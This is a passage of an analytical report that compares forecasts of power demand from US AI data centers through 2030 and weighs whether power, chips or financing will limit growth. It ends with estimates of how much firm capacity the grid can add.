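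Microsoft's experience fits both sides of the argument. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company was short of power rather than chips, according to *AI's bottleneck is power*, and Microsoft was not short of money. Epoch AI would say that companies complain because the obstacles are real and they want cheaper power, not because they cannot overcome them. In 2026 Microsoft signed contracts for more than 10 GW of computing capacity, and it has secured over 5 GW of on-site generation. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the 10 GW to add capacity from late 2027 and in 2028. Microsoft therefore faces a wait of a year or more, but a new data center takes 18 to 24 months to build anyway, so the lack of power may account for only a small part of the wait.

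## The view that demand is overstated or that chips and money run out first

Anthropic and Epoch AI disagree about how quickly the United States can supply power, but both assume that AI developers could use tens of gigawatts more if they had it. Some analysts doubt that assumption. One claim is that demand forecasts are inflated, so the shortage is smaller than it looks. Another is that developers will run out of chips or money before power, in which case a power shortage might hardly delay AI.

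### Requests for power that nobody will use

Developers often ask several utilities to connect the same data center, then build it wherever they get the best offer. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025), written for an environmental law group, explains that a request costs little and that developers sign a binding contract only after the utility tells them what the connection will cost and when it will be ready. A former Google engineering director estimated that there are five to ten times as many requests as data centers being built. Public interest groups told the federal energy regulator that PJM cannot check whether a project in one utility's forecast also appears in another's.

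Utilities have little reason to question forecasts of data center demand. Many earn a regulated return on the plants and lines they build, and if the data center never arrives, much of the cost falls on other customers. Washington State's public power system planned five nuclear plants based on 1970s forecasts and completed only one, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026). Some customers in the Pacific Northwest still pay for the others. Those forecasts covered electricity demand in general, so the case shows that a bad forecast can be expensive but isn't evidence that AI forecasts are wrong.

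The case of AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, shows how much of a queue for power can disappear. E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* reports that by the summer of 2025 the utility had stopped connecting new data centers because 50 customers had asked for about 30 GW. That July, the state's utilities commission ordered stricter terms for data centers (PUCO, 2025). Customers had 45 days to request and pay for a formal study, which the law firm Vorys said would cost $10,000 to $100,000.

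| Stage | Data center demand |
| --- | --- |
| Requests in the queue, mid-2025 | 30–38 GW |
| Customers who paid for a study, September 2025 | 13.0 GW |
| Amount AEP then put in its forecast | 11.1 GW |
| Contracts signed under the new terms by February 2026 | 5.6 GW |

The higher queue figure and the two September figures come from a filing to PJM by AEP (2025), the utility's parent company. Even after a fee had removed most of the queue, the company's forecast was twice the amount customers signed for five months later. Ohio manufacturers say the numbers were inflated from the beginning, according to the Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026).

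But the remaining contracts are still large. Including those signed before the new terms, AEP Ohio has agreements for nearly 18 GW, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*. Its customers' combined demand peaked at between 8 and 10.5 GW in recent years. Speculative requests can also delay other projects. A developer with money, chips and a site could not get a connection from AEP Ohio while the utility was sorting through 30 GW of requests, most of which never went ahead.

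### Discounting the national forecasts

*Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running*, by Wilson, Meyer and colleagues at the consultancy Grid Strategies (2025), estimates that utilities nationwide overstate data center growth by about 25 GW. Utilities' forecasts of five-year growth in peak demand rose from 24 GW in 2022 to 166 GW in 2025. Data centers account for about 90 GW of the latest figure, but market analysts expect them to add only about 65 GW.

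Their comparison has weaknesses. One of the lower estimates uses chip shipments that the investment bank TD Cowen expected in mid-2024, and another comes from a database that may not include every project. Wilson and colleagues also say that the overall forecast could be too low. Their argument that the forecasts overstate data centers' average power use is more convincing. The forecasts imply that new customers will average 96% of their peak demand, but large data centers in Dominion's Virginia territory averaged 82% in 2024. That error inflates forecasts of energy more than forecasts of peak demand.

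London Economics asked whether the world could make enough chips to meet forecasts of US data center growth. It added up forecasts covering 77% of the US power system and found 57 GW of growth from 2025 to 2030. For chip supply, it started from the 3.85 million AI chips shipped in 2023 and assumed that output would grow by an average of 10.7% a year. At 1.5 to 1.75 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, all the chips made worldwide from 2025 to 2030 would draw 63 GW. The United States would need 90% of them to reach the forecast growth, although it currently buys less than half.

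The result depends heavily on the 10.7%, which London Economics based on forecasts for the whole semiconductor industry. If the United States took half of the chips, output would need to grow by about 27% a year to supply the 57 GW. Installations of AI chips have grown much faster than that. The chips installed in 2025 had 2.7 times the total computing power of those installed in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If computing per watt improved by 40%, the power needed by each year's new chips grew by about 90%.

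London Economics also counted only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, leaving out those that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Its method gives about 20 GW for chips sold from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI counts about 30 GW for all the major makers' chips sold by the end of 2025, very few of which were sold before 2023. Epoch's figure is already well above Schneider Electric's 2023 forecast for 2028. Utilities may be forecasting too much demand now, but some earlier forecasts for AI were much too low.

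Spending has kept rising too. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies spent $156.1 billion on capital projects in the first quarter of 2026, almost exactly what Epoch AI had projected in February. On that trend they will spend $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Wilson and colleagues counted 16 data centers of at least 1 GW due to open in 2026 and 2027, totaling nearly 30 GW, and builders had started on about half by late 2025. Little of this had shown up in utilities' sales by then. Utility Dive reported that many utilities were still delivering about the same amount of electricity as before. The spending shows that developers are serious, but some of it is abroad, and it doesn't confirm any particular figure for US demand.

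Most of this criticism doesn't apply to Anthropic's 50 GW figure, because the company based it on the size of training runs, not on connection requests. London Economics also cites slow deliveries of turbines and transformers as a reason to expect less demand, but that confuses demand with supply. If a missing transformer delays a data center, the developer still needs the power, even if the utility's forecast ends up looking too high.

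### Chips and memory

Growth in chip supply could slow by about half from its 2025 pace without ruling out a US need for 50 GW in 2028. The world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, so its power needs roughly doubled. If the power needed by all AI chips ever sold instead grew by 50% a year from 30 GW at the end of 2025, it would reach about 100 GW at the end of 2028. If the United States had half of the chips, they would need 50 GW, which matches Anthropic's estimate.

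AI chip production can grow faster than the semiconductor industry because it can take factory capacity from phone and computer chips. CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* considers a scenario where US power demand from AI reaches 84 GW in 2030. It estimates that AI would then need 15–50% of the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. CSIS considers that manageable, barring a war over Taiwan. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC plans to spend up to $56 billion on capacity in 2026 and that its customers are asking for more.

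Memory may limit AI chip production more than the processors themselves do. It makes up nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That share suggests that memory is scarce, but it doesn't show how many fewer chips will be made as a result.

Developers want more computing than they can get. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. The price of renting an AI chip for an hour also rose by about 30% in early 2026, which is good evidence that the demand is real. But the increase is weak evidence about which limit comes first, because rents rise whenever working chips are scarce, whether the cause is a shortage of processors, memory, buildings or power lines.

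### Money

A shortage of money looks less likely in the next two years than it did in 2025. When Anthropic announced its $50 billion building plan that November, its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that other companies have since raised to supply Anthropic with computing capacity. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy more than 1 GW of Google's chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. They lent another $15.2 billion to build five data centers with 1.43 GW of IT power.

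Most of the lenders relied on other companies as well as Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the chip systems, promised to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google gave conditional support for the buildings. Investors lent the remaining $4.5 billion without Broadcom's promise, but they charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected part of the debt, partly because they are repaid last.

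Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 GW this way by 2028, for Anthropic, OpenAI and others. At the same cost per gigawatt, the chips would need up to $690 billion of debt, including about $600 billion with a guarantee like Broadcom's. One supplier seems unlikely to guarantee that much. But developers' own revenue is growing quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later.

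The Information reaches the opposite conclusion in its introduction to a panel of executives from three companies that rent out AI chips, saying that capital has become the main bottleneck. Both could be right, since a small cloud company may struggle to borrow $50 billion for a gigawatt even while Google's backing makes borrowing easy for Anthropic.

Money becomes a more serious limit near the end of the decade. Frontier developers can outgrow the rest of the industry for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's computing. After that, Epoch AI estimates that total spending would have to more than double every year for frontier developers' computing to keep growing fourfold annually. Starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, that would mean over $2 trillion in 2028 and $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Otherwise,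 it still expects progress to continue, because steady spending would add chips and each generation of chips is better.

### Why larger projects take longer

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth would slow even if no single input ran out, because larger projects take longer. A developer can rent a few hundred chips almost immediately. Buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a very large data center or power plant takes two to three years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it.

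OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing equipment at the time, and the total was growing by a factor of 2.2 each year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. Epoch AI's best guess was that longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

Epoch AI gets a five-year delay because it lets the delays from each stage of investment accumulate. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold increases, so one extra year for each would add less than two years. But Epoch AI assumes that investors pay for one stage, wait to see what it earns, and only then pay for the next. If they order the next stage early, the waits overlap and much of the delay disappears. The rate of one year per tenfold increase is also uncertain, since a later passage in the article gives eight months and calls four months plausible.

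Investors have so far not waited for revenue to grow, and they assembled much of Anthropic's financing before its revenue jumped in 2026. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as the year before. OpenAI's power capacity also tripled in 2025, to 1.9 GW, and its internal forecast for 2027 implies growth of about 2.5 times a year if "low double-digit" gigawatts means 12. That is a mild slowdown, and 2035 now looks too late. The argument is stronger for the largest steps, because no amount of money can get a chip factory built in a few months.

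### Counting only the delay that power causes

Because of these limits, the delay from a power shortage should be measured only from the day everything else is ready until the day the power arrives. If the chips arrive after the power, the shortage causes no delay.

Suppose a developer decides in January 2027 to build a new data center. The building takes two years and the power plant takes three, so the power is ready in January 2030, a year after the building.

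| Supply of chips | Chips arrive | Computing starts | Delay caused by power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing factories deliver on time | January 2029 | January 2030 | 12 months |
| A memory shortage delays delivery | September 2029 | January 2030 | 4 months |
| The chips need a new factory, which takes 4½ years | July 2031 | July 2031 | None |

In the last row, the power plant could be another 18 months late without delaying the project. In the second row, ending the memory shortage would not help, because the chips would sit in a building without power. An analyst who added the 8-month memory delay to the 12-month power delay would get 20 months, but the project is only 12 months late.

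Anthropic's lenders expect to release their money in about 16 stages as equipment arrives over a little more than a year, so a late power connection might hold up only some of the chips. Limits on power, money and chips also affect each other. Lenders financed Anthropic's data centers at sites whose developers already had access to power, and a chipmaker that sees its customers waiting for electricity has less reason to build a factory. A lack of power may therefore cause some delays that seem to come from a lack of money or chips.

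For 2028, chip supply and funding both seem able to keep up, so if power arrived a month late, developers would probably lose most of a month of computing. By 2030 they would need far more money and perhaps new chip factories, so they could lose much less computing from the same delay.

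## How many gigawatts AI is projected to need

Anthropic's 50 GW projection starts from the power needed for one training run. Epoch AI and RAND have also forecast the size of such a run, using arithmetic that anyone can check.

### One training run

The most detailed forecast is *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which Epoch AI prepared for EPRI, a nonprofit energy research organization. To project power demand, it divides the growth in computing by the gains in chip efficiency and by the increase in run length. More efficient chips do more calculations per watt. Longer runs spread the calculations over more days, so a developer needs fewer chips at once.

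The computing that goes into the largest models has grown 4–5 times a year since 2018. EPRI's worked example uses 4 times, with runs getting 26% longer and chips getting 40% more efficient each year:

4 ÷ 1.26 ÷ 1.4 = 2.27

Power should therefore grow by a factor of about 2.3 a year. EPRI also estimated the growth directly, from the hardware that developers used for leading models, and got a factor of 2.2. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster that drew 22 MW, and about two years later xAI trained Grok 3 at a site with a peak capacity of around 150 MW.

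EPRI's forecast changes two of these numbers. It expects runs to lengthen by only 10–20% a year, because many already last about 100 days and developers are under pressure to release new models every few months. (At 26% a year, runs would last 400 days within six years. Past 14 or 15 months, a developer would do better to wait for newer chips and start later.) EPRI also expects efficiency to improve by 33–52% a year. The higher figure assumes that developers switch to a less precise number format, which could let each chip do up to twice as many calculations. With computing growing 4.2 times a year and the middle of each range, the result is higher than the past trend:

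4.2 ÷ 1.15 ÷ 1.42 = 2.6

EPRI's own simulation also gives growth of 2.6 times a year, with a range of 2.2 to 2.9. The next table applies those rates to a starting value of 80 MW at the beginning of 2025, the power draw of the largest run on EPRI's fitted trend.

| Growth per year | Start of 2028 | Start of 2029 | Start of 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.2 times | 0.9 GW | 1.9 GW | 4.1 GW |
| 2.6 times | 1.4 GW | 3.7 GW | 9.5 GW |
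| 2.9 times | 2.0 GW | 5.7 GW | 16.4 GW |

These match EPRI's published ranges of 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030, which shows that "by 2030" means the start of that year. If Anthropic's forecast of a 5 GW run in 2028 refers to the end of that year, it is near the top of EPRI's range for that date, though far above the 1–2 GW for the start of 2028. In March 2025 Anthropic had expected 5 GW runs by 2027, which EPRI considered much faster than the historical trend.

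EPRI's starting point of 80 MW is probably too low, since Grok 3's site had almost twice that. The growth rate may be too high, because if runs stop getting much longer, developers might accept slower growth in computing instead of building larger clusters to compensate. In that case, power would keep growing by a factor of 2.2 a year and computing by a factor of about 3.6. EPRI also did not model whether anyone could supply the power, and it was unsure that a 10 GW run would be feasible by 2030.

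TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025* quotes RAND's January 2025 estimate that the largest training runs might need as much as 1 GW at one site by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030. Both figures are within EPRI's ranges or at their edge. This agreement is only weak evidence for the figures, because RAND and EPRI both extended the same trend in training compute.

Developers have built single sites faster than either forecast. Amazon's New Carlisle site and xAI's Colossus 2 each passed 1 GW of facility power in 2026, over a year before RAND's date. A site can be larger than any training run on it, because developers may split it between several jobs. The power of the largest single site has doubled every ten months, which is growth of 2.3x a year and within EPRI's range for training runs.

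The record may not keep doubling every ten months. At that pace, it would reach 2,263 MW of IT power around October 2027, but the largest site on Epoch AI's list of projects under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, is not due to reach that size until the second quarter of 2028. A developer could still announce a larger site or expand an existing one, but would have little time to build it for a 2028 opening.

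The five largest planned sites total 9.1 GW of IT power, or 11–12 GW at the meter, and belong to several companies. A 4 GW run at the start of 2030 would need only two of them linked together, while a 16 GW run would need more power than all five could supply. Developers can link distant sites, as Google did to train its Gemini models across several metropolitan areas, and Epoch AI has outlined a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Based on current construction, the lower half of EPRI's range looks much more likely than the upper half.

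### From one run to all of AI

The power needed for a training run isn't enough to determine AI's total demand, because companies divide their computing differently between training and other uses. EPRI cites a report that OpenAI's projected computing costs for 2024 were $3 billion for training, $2 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. An older paper from Facebook reported that 20% of AI power capacity went to training and 70% to inference. Total demand would be two times training power with OpenAI's split and five times with Facebook's.

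The largest training run's power use is also growing faster than the total for all AI. EPRI estimated that AI worldwide used roughly 10 GW in early 2025, of which Grok 3's 150 MW was about 1.5%. It expected the total to pass 100 GW by 2030, when a 4–16 GW run would use 4–16% of 100 GW. For a run that large, either one developer would have to devote a much larger share of the world's AI chips to a single model, or the total would have to be well above 100 GW.

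Most forecasters therefore estimate the total separately, by counting chips, spending or buildings.

### How forecasters count the total

EPRI started with 10 GW of AI capacity worldwide in early 2025 and assumed that half was in the United States. The US share is uncertain. The country accounts for 45% of the electricity that data centers use worldwide, but for 75% of the computing in a public dataset of AI supercomputers. EPRI then tried four growth rates:

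- Nvidia's installed computing was growing 2.3 times a year. Dividing by the 40% gain in efficiency gives 64% growth in power, and 60 GW in the United States by 2030.
- If chip production allowed 70% growth, the United States would have 70 GW.
- If spending by the largest cloud companies kept growing 40% a year, it would have 50 GW.
- If their spending grew only 5% a year, as Bloomberg Intelligence forecast, it would have 30 GW.

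EPRI summed this up as "more than 50 GW", which Epoch AI called plausible. The 50 GW estimate based on cloud spending may be low. EPRI calculates that 2025 spending could buy 10 GW of new capacity. If that amount grew by 40% a year, the world would have about 120 GW at the start of 2030, including 60 GW in the United States. However, EPRI notes that replacing worn-out chips would use some of the spending.

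RAND's *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025) gives a much higher total. It projects that AI data centers worldwide will need an additional 10 GW in 2025, 68 GW in total by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. EPRI reports that RAND assumed 70% yearly growth, but EPRI used the same rate and got only 140 GW worldwide.

The two totals differ because of what grows by 70%. EPRI applied the rate to all the capacity in use. RAND's figures fit a calculation in which each year's new capacity grows by 70%:

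| Year | New capacity worldwide | Total at year-end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 10 GW | 21 GW |
| 2026 | 17 GW | 38 GW |
| 2027 | 29 GW | 67 GW |
| 2028 | 49 GW | 116 GW |
| 2029 | 84 GW | 199 GW |
| 2030 | 142 GW | 341 GW |

The totals are close to RAND's figures of 68 GW for 2027, 117 GW for 2028 and 327 GW for 2030. RAND's 2030 figure also seems to be for the end of 2030, a year later than EPRI's, and the extra year adds 142 GW at these rates.

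CSIS projected US spending on generative AI, used falling chip prices to work out how many chips the money would buy, and multiplied by the power each chip needs. It assumed that the power needed for one H100's worth of computing would fall from 1,400 watts in 2024 to 249 watts in 2030. If the AI boom lasts at least eight years, new capacity grows from 3 GW in 2024 to 39 GW in 2030, and the total reaches 84 GW after subtracting worn-out chips. CSIS also modeled booms that end in 2028 or after two years. It calibrated the model with SemiAnalysis's data, so the model is not a fully independent check on SemiAnalysis.

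SemiAnalysis itself forecasts data centers building by building. In June 2026, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected US construction to go "from +21GW in 2026 to +84GW by 2030". They don't label these figures as yearly additions, but the rest of their forecast makes sense only if they are, because they also expect data centers to buy more than 50 GW of on-site power equipment a year by 2029. If 84 GW were the total added from 2026 through 2030, additions after 2026 would average about 16 GW a year, far too little to need that much equipment.

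If additions grow by the same percentage each year, from 21 GW to 84 GW, they total about 235 GW over the five years, nearly a third of the 745 GW that all US customers used at the 2024 peak. SemiAnalysis projects that the country would add 84 GW in 2030 alone, which is the same number CSIS gives for AI's total that year.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's forecasts cover all US data centers. Its 2024 forecast estimated the electricity that processors and other equipment would use, and projected 74–132 GW for 2028, up from about 40 GW in 2024. EPRI's summary lists this forecast as both 74–132 GW and 45–90 GW. The higher range fits data centers that use half of their capacity on average, as Berkeley Lab assumes in its 2026 update, while the lower range fits data centers that use about three-quarters or more. The update projects 148 GW for 2030, which suggests that Berkeley Lab still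 expects rapid growth.

The IEA reports its data center forecasts as energy use, not power. *Powering Data* (Prasad, Kim and Wagner, 2026) charts the IEA's base case, in which all data centers worldwide use 945 TWh in 2030, an average draw of 108 GW. EPRI lists the IEA forecast as 60 GW, which matches the increase in average draw since 2024, not the total.

| Forecast | Date | Amount | Area | Data centers | What the amount measures |
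| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EPRI | Start of 2030 | 30–70 GW | US | AI | Facility capacity |
| RAND | 2027 | 68 GW | World | AI | Total power capacity |
| RAND | 2030 | 327 GW | World | AI | Total power capacity |
| CSIS, longest boom | 2030 | 84 GW | US | Generative AI | Facility capacity |
| Berkeley Lab, 2024 | 2028 | 74–132 GW | US | All | Facility capacity |
| Berkeley Lab, 2026 | 2030 | 148 GW | US | All | Grid connections |
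| IEA base case | 2030 | 108 GW | World | All | Average facility draw |
| SemiAnalysis, older forecast | 2028 | 56 GW | US | AI | IT capacity |
| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | During 2026 | 21 GW added | US | All | Gross power demand |
| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | During 2030 | 84 GW added | US | All | Gross power demand |

### What developers have built

The early forecasts were too low for the first year they covered. Epoch AI estimates that AI capacity worldwide reached about 30 GW at the end of 2025. EPRI's two fastest growth rates give only 16–17 GW for that date. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations' telecommunications agency (ITU), gives 21 GW for 2025, in line with RAND's projection.

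Part of the gap comes from how the two estimates convert chip power to facility power. Epoch AI multiplied the chips' rated power by 2.5, while EPRI allowed about 1,500 watts for each 700-watt H100, a multiple of 2.1. With EPRI's multiple, Epoch AI's 30 GW becomes about 26 GW. Epoch AI's estimate also counts chips that had been sold but may not have been installed yet. A large share of the chips would have to be idle to bring the total down to EPRI's 17 GW.

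Growth seems to have continued in 2026, though the evidence is rougher. In September Epoch AI estimated that the 86 sites it tracked held 44% of the world's AI computing. By November it tracked 96 sites, with 19.6 GW of facility power. If those sites also have about 44% of the world's AI power, the world total is around 45 GW. The total could be higher, because many of the tracked sites are new and do more computing per watt than older ones, or lower, because the ten added sites raise the share that Epoch AI covers.

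A rise from 30 GW to 45 GW in about ten months is growth of 50–60% a year. That is hard to reconcile with 21 GW of new US data centers in 2026, unless a large part of that capacity is used for something other than AI or opens in the last weeks of the year.

In September 2025 OpenAI announced five new sites for its Stargate data center project that would bring it to nearly 7 GW over three years, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces five new sites for Stargate data center project* (2025). By April 2026 the plan had grown to more than 9 GW at seven US sites, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026).

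| Stargate site | Planned facility power | Expected completion, as of April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Late 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Late 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Late 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Late 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Late 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Unknown |

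Only Abilene was running in April, at about 0.3 GW. Epoch AI had first estimated 0.6 GW but halved the figure after a post by Oracle, which owns the hardware there, implied that less was in use. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records 824 MW of IT power at Abilene on November 1, 2026, or about 1.2 GW of total facility power. That is the site's full planned size, which it reached in the quarter Epoch AI had projected.

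The SoftBank sites are behind their original schedule. In September 2025 OpenAI said that Milam County and Lordstown could reach 1.5 GW within 18 months, or by about March 2027. Epoch AI now expects Milam County to be complete in late 2028, more than a year and a half later, and Lordstown has no completion date.

Abilene is about an eighth of the planned total. Five other sites, totaling 8 GW, have the same completion date, so a shortage of a part they all need could push most of the project into 2029. Project Jupiter, the New Mexico site whose permits are held up in court, is the largest of the five.

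Plans also move between companies. OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site. Counting only OpenAI's canceled projects would suggest that demand had dropped, even though Abilene will still need the power.

### How much the forecasts still disagree

Much of the difference between the forecasts disappears when they are converted to a common measure. The table below uses the facility capacity of US AI data centers at the end of each year. The conversions assume that the United States has half of the world total and that AI data centers use 70% of their capacity on average.

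For Berkeley Lab, it subtracts an average of 20 GW for ordinary data centers, about what all US data centers drew in 2023. For the IEA, it takes AI's 15% share of the 415 TWh that data centers used worldwide in 2024 and multiplies that amount by four, the growth EPRI reports from the IEA's forecast. For SemiAnalysis, it adds the yearly figures to 15 GW, half of Epoch AI's world total for 2025, and treats all the new capacity as AI, so the result is an upper limit.

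| Basis | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IEA | – | 20 GW |
| EPRI | 25–40 GW | 40–120 GW |
| Berkeley Lab | 25–65 GW | 75–100 GW |
| CSIS, longest boom | – | 84 GW |
| RAND | 58 GW | 164 GW |
| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | Up to 108 GW | Up to 250 GW |
| 15 GW in 2025, growing 35% a year | 37 GW | 67 GW |
| 15 GW in 2025, growing 50% a year | 51 GW | 114 GW |
| 15 GW in 2025, growing 70% a year | 74 GW | 213 GW |

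The IEA figure is already out of date, because it implies about 40 GW of AI capacity worldwide in 2030, a level the world probably passed in 2026. The IEA may define AI data centers more narrowly than Epoch AI does, but that can't explain much of a four-year difference. The low end of EPRI's range also looks unlikely now. For the United States to have only 40 GW at the end of 2030, its capacity growth would have to slow to about 22% a year, less than half the recent pace.

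SemiAnalysis's figure for 2030 seems too high. At $30–50 billion per gigawatt of IT power, building 84 GW in one year would cost roughly $2–4 trillion, depending on how much of that capacity is IT power. Epoch AI thinks the industry could spend that much by 2030 only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

Without these extremes, the projections for US AI data centers are about 40–75 GW at the end of 2028 and 65–165 GW at the end of 2030. Anthropic's 50 GW is within the 2028 range. The 2030 range is wider mainly because differences in growth compound, and whether capacity will grow 35% or 60% a year can't be determined by any method of counting. If the United States has more than half of the world's AI capacity, as the supercomputer dataset suggests, both ranges are too low.

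The forecasts also differ in whether they account for limits on power. EPRI left those limits out, so its estimates are closer to what developers would use if power were available. SemiAnalysis tracks actual buildings, and developers choose where and when to build partly by when they can get electricity, so its forecast already reflects some of those limits. Some of the slower growth in Epoch AI's figures for 2026 may also come from sites waiting for power. Subtracting the grid's supply from forecasts that power limits have already lowered could understate the shortfall.

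## How much firm capacity the grid can add by 2030

US AI data centers had about 15 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, and most forecasts put them at 65–165 GW by the end of 2030. The grid can supply that growth only if new power plants open and can deliver when the grid is most strained. RAND's *How Much More Power Can the U.S. Grid Provide for AI?* (2026) estimates that the country could add about 82 GW of such capacity by 2030. Only 33 GW comes from plants on the grid, and the other 49 GW comes from solar panels and batteries on customers' property, which reduce how much power those customers draw from the grid at peak hours.

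### From 1,015 GW of plans to 33 GW

A company that wants to connect a power plant joins the grid operator's interconnection queue and waits while engineers study how the plant would affect the network. RAND started with the queues of October 2024 and federal data for areas without a regional operator. Its table shows 1,015 GW of planned plants, although its text gives 1,086 GW. RAND then made three reductions:

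- It applied historical completion rates for each region and type of plant, which left 151 GW.
- It converted this to accredited capacity and took off losses in transmission lines, which left 77 GW.
- It subtracted 44 GW of accredited capacity at plants due to retire in 2025–2030, which left 33 GW.

| Type of plant | Planned | Expected to open | Accredited | Retiring | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
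| Batteries | 451 GW | 65 GW | 50 GW | 0 | 50 GW |
| Solar | 314 GW | 42 GW | 5 GW | 0 | 5 GW |
| Wind | 114 GW | 19 GW | 4 GW | 0 | 4 GW |
| Hybrid plants | 68 GW | 5 GW | 3 GW | 0 | 3 GW |
| Gas | 64 GW | 19 GW | 14 GW | 12 GW | 2 GW |
| Coal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 31 GW | −31 GW |
| All types, including small ones | 1,015 GW | 151 GW | 77 GW | 44 GW | 33 GW |

Completion rates make the largest difference, because RAND expects companies to finish only about 15% of the planned capacity, or 151 GW. TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026) mistakenly describes the 151 GW as planned capacity.

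The result is very sensitive to those rates. RAND (2025) calculated that raising every completion rate by one percentage point would add 5 GW of available capacity. If the rates were six or seven points lower, new plants would only replace those that retire.

Some of the rates already look too low. RAND expects 42 GW of new solar over six years, but CSIS counted 30 GW in 2024 alone. The estimate appears to come from RAND's *Assessing the United States' Additional AI Power Capacity by 2030* (2025). Its queue data also predate most of the recent rush to order gas plants.

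### The 49 GW on customers' property

Customers' solar panels and batteries free up grid capacity for data centers by lowering demand at peak hours. TechRepublic gives their nameplate capacity as 149 GW, so RAND counts about a third of it as firm. RAND's estimate excludes the gas plants that AI developers are building for their own sites.

The 49 GW includes 12 GW that customers already had in 2024, according to RAND's yearly figures, so the growth through 2030 is 37 GW. Adding the 33 GW from the grid gives about 70 GW of new capacity, not 82 GW.

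More than half of the growth also comes in 2029 and 2030, when RAND expects customers to add 10 GW a year, up from 3.5 GW a year in 2027 and 2028. By the end of 2028, they would have added only 17 GW. RAND took these figures from national projections rather than announced projects, so they are weaker evidence than the queues. The same panels may also be counted twice, since a utility's forecast of peak demand may already allow for them.

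### Texas and the rest of the country

Texas accounts for 69 GW of RAND's 82 GW. The last column below recalculates the totals using only the customer-side growth after 2024.

| Region | Grid plants, after retirements | Customer side in 2030 | RAND's total | Total with only new customer-side capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas (ERCOT) | 59.0 GW | 10.0 GW | 69.0 GW | 67.0 GW |
| New England | 3.3 GW | 1.0 GW | 4.3 GW | 4.1 GW |
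| New York | 0.4 GW | 3.3 GW | 3.6 GW | 2.9 GW |
| California | −1.7 GW | 3.6 GW | 1.9 GW | −1.1 GW |
| Great Plains (SPP) | −1.7 GW | 3.5 GW | 1.8 GW | 1.3 GW |
| PJM | −5.3 GW | 4.7 GW | −0.7 GW | −1.5 GW |
| MISO | −12.0 GW | 11.2 GW | −0.8 GW | −3.0 GW |
| Areas with no regional operator | −9.4 GW | 12.0 GW | 2.7 GW | 0.3 GW |
| United States | 33 GW | 49 GW | 82 GW | 70 GW |

Outside Texas, retirements exceed new grid plants by 26 GW. Customers' solar panels and batteries more than make up the difference, but the total is still only about 3 GW higher than in 2024. Texas can send little power to other states because its grid has only small links to its neighbors. Developers can build new training sites in Texas, but that doesn't supply power to a data center waiting for it in Virginia or Ohio.

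The Texas figure is also less certain than the others. About 30 GW of it comes from projects active in the queue in October 2024, and another 32 GW comes from "forecast additions", which seem to be projects RAND expected to join the queue later. Without forecast additions, the national total would be 42 GW of new accredited capacity against 44 GW of retirements, a net loss of 2 GW. RAND also relied on ERCOT's own figures for how many Texas projects get finished.

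RAND's estimate for PJM, however, may be too low. Because PJM had paused new requests, RAND forecast no additions there beyond 2.1 GW of accredited capacity from active projects. By June 2026, about 57 GW of projects in PJM had cleared their studies and received or signed connection agreements, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. If only a quarter of that capacity opened and was accredited at a third of its nameplate value, PJM would gain nearly 5 GW of accredited capacity.

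### Why SemiAnalysis expects more capacity but no headroom

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis forecast supply by tracking 40,000 generating units, using satellite images and data on construction times. They expect the grid to gain barely 15 GW of accredited capacity a year at first, rising to more than 20 GW a year by the end of the decade. If the annual gain rises steadily, the grid would add about 88 GW from 2026 through 2030.

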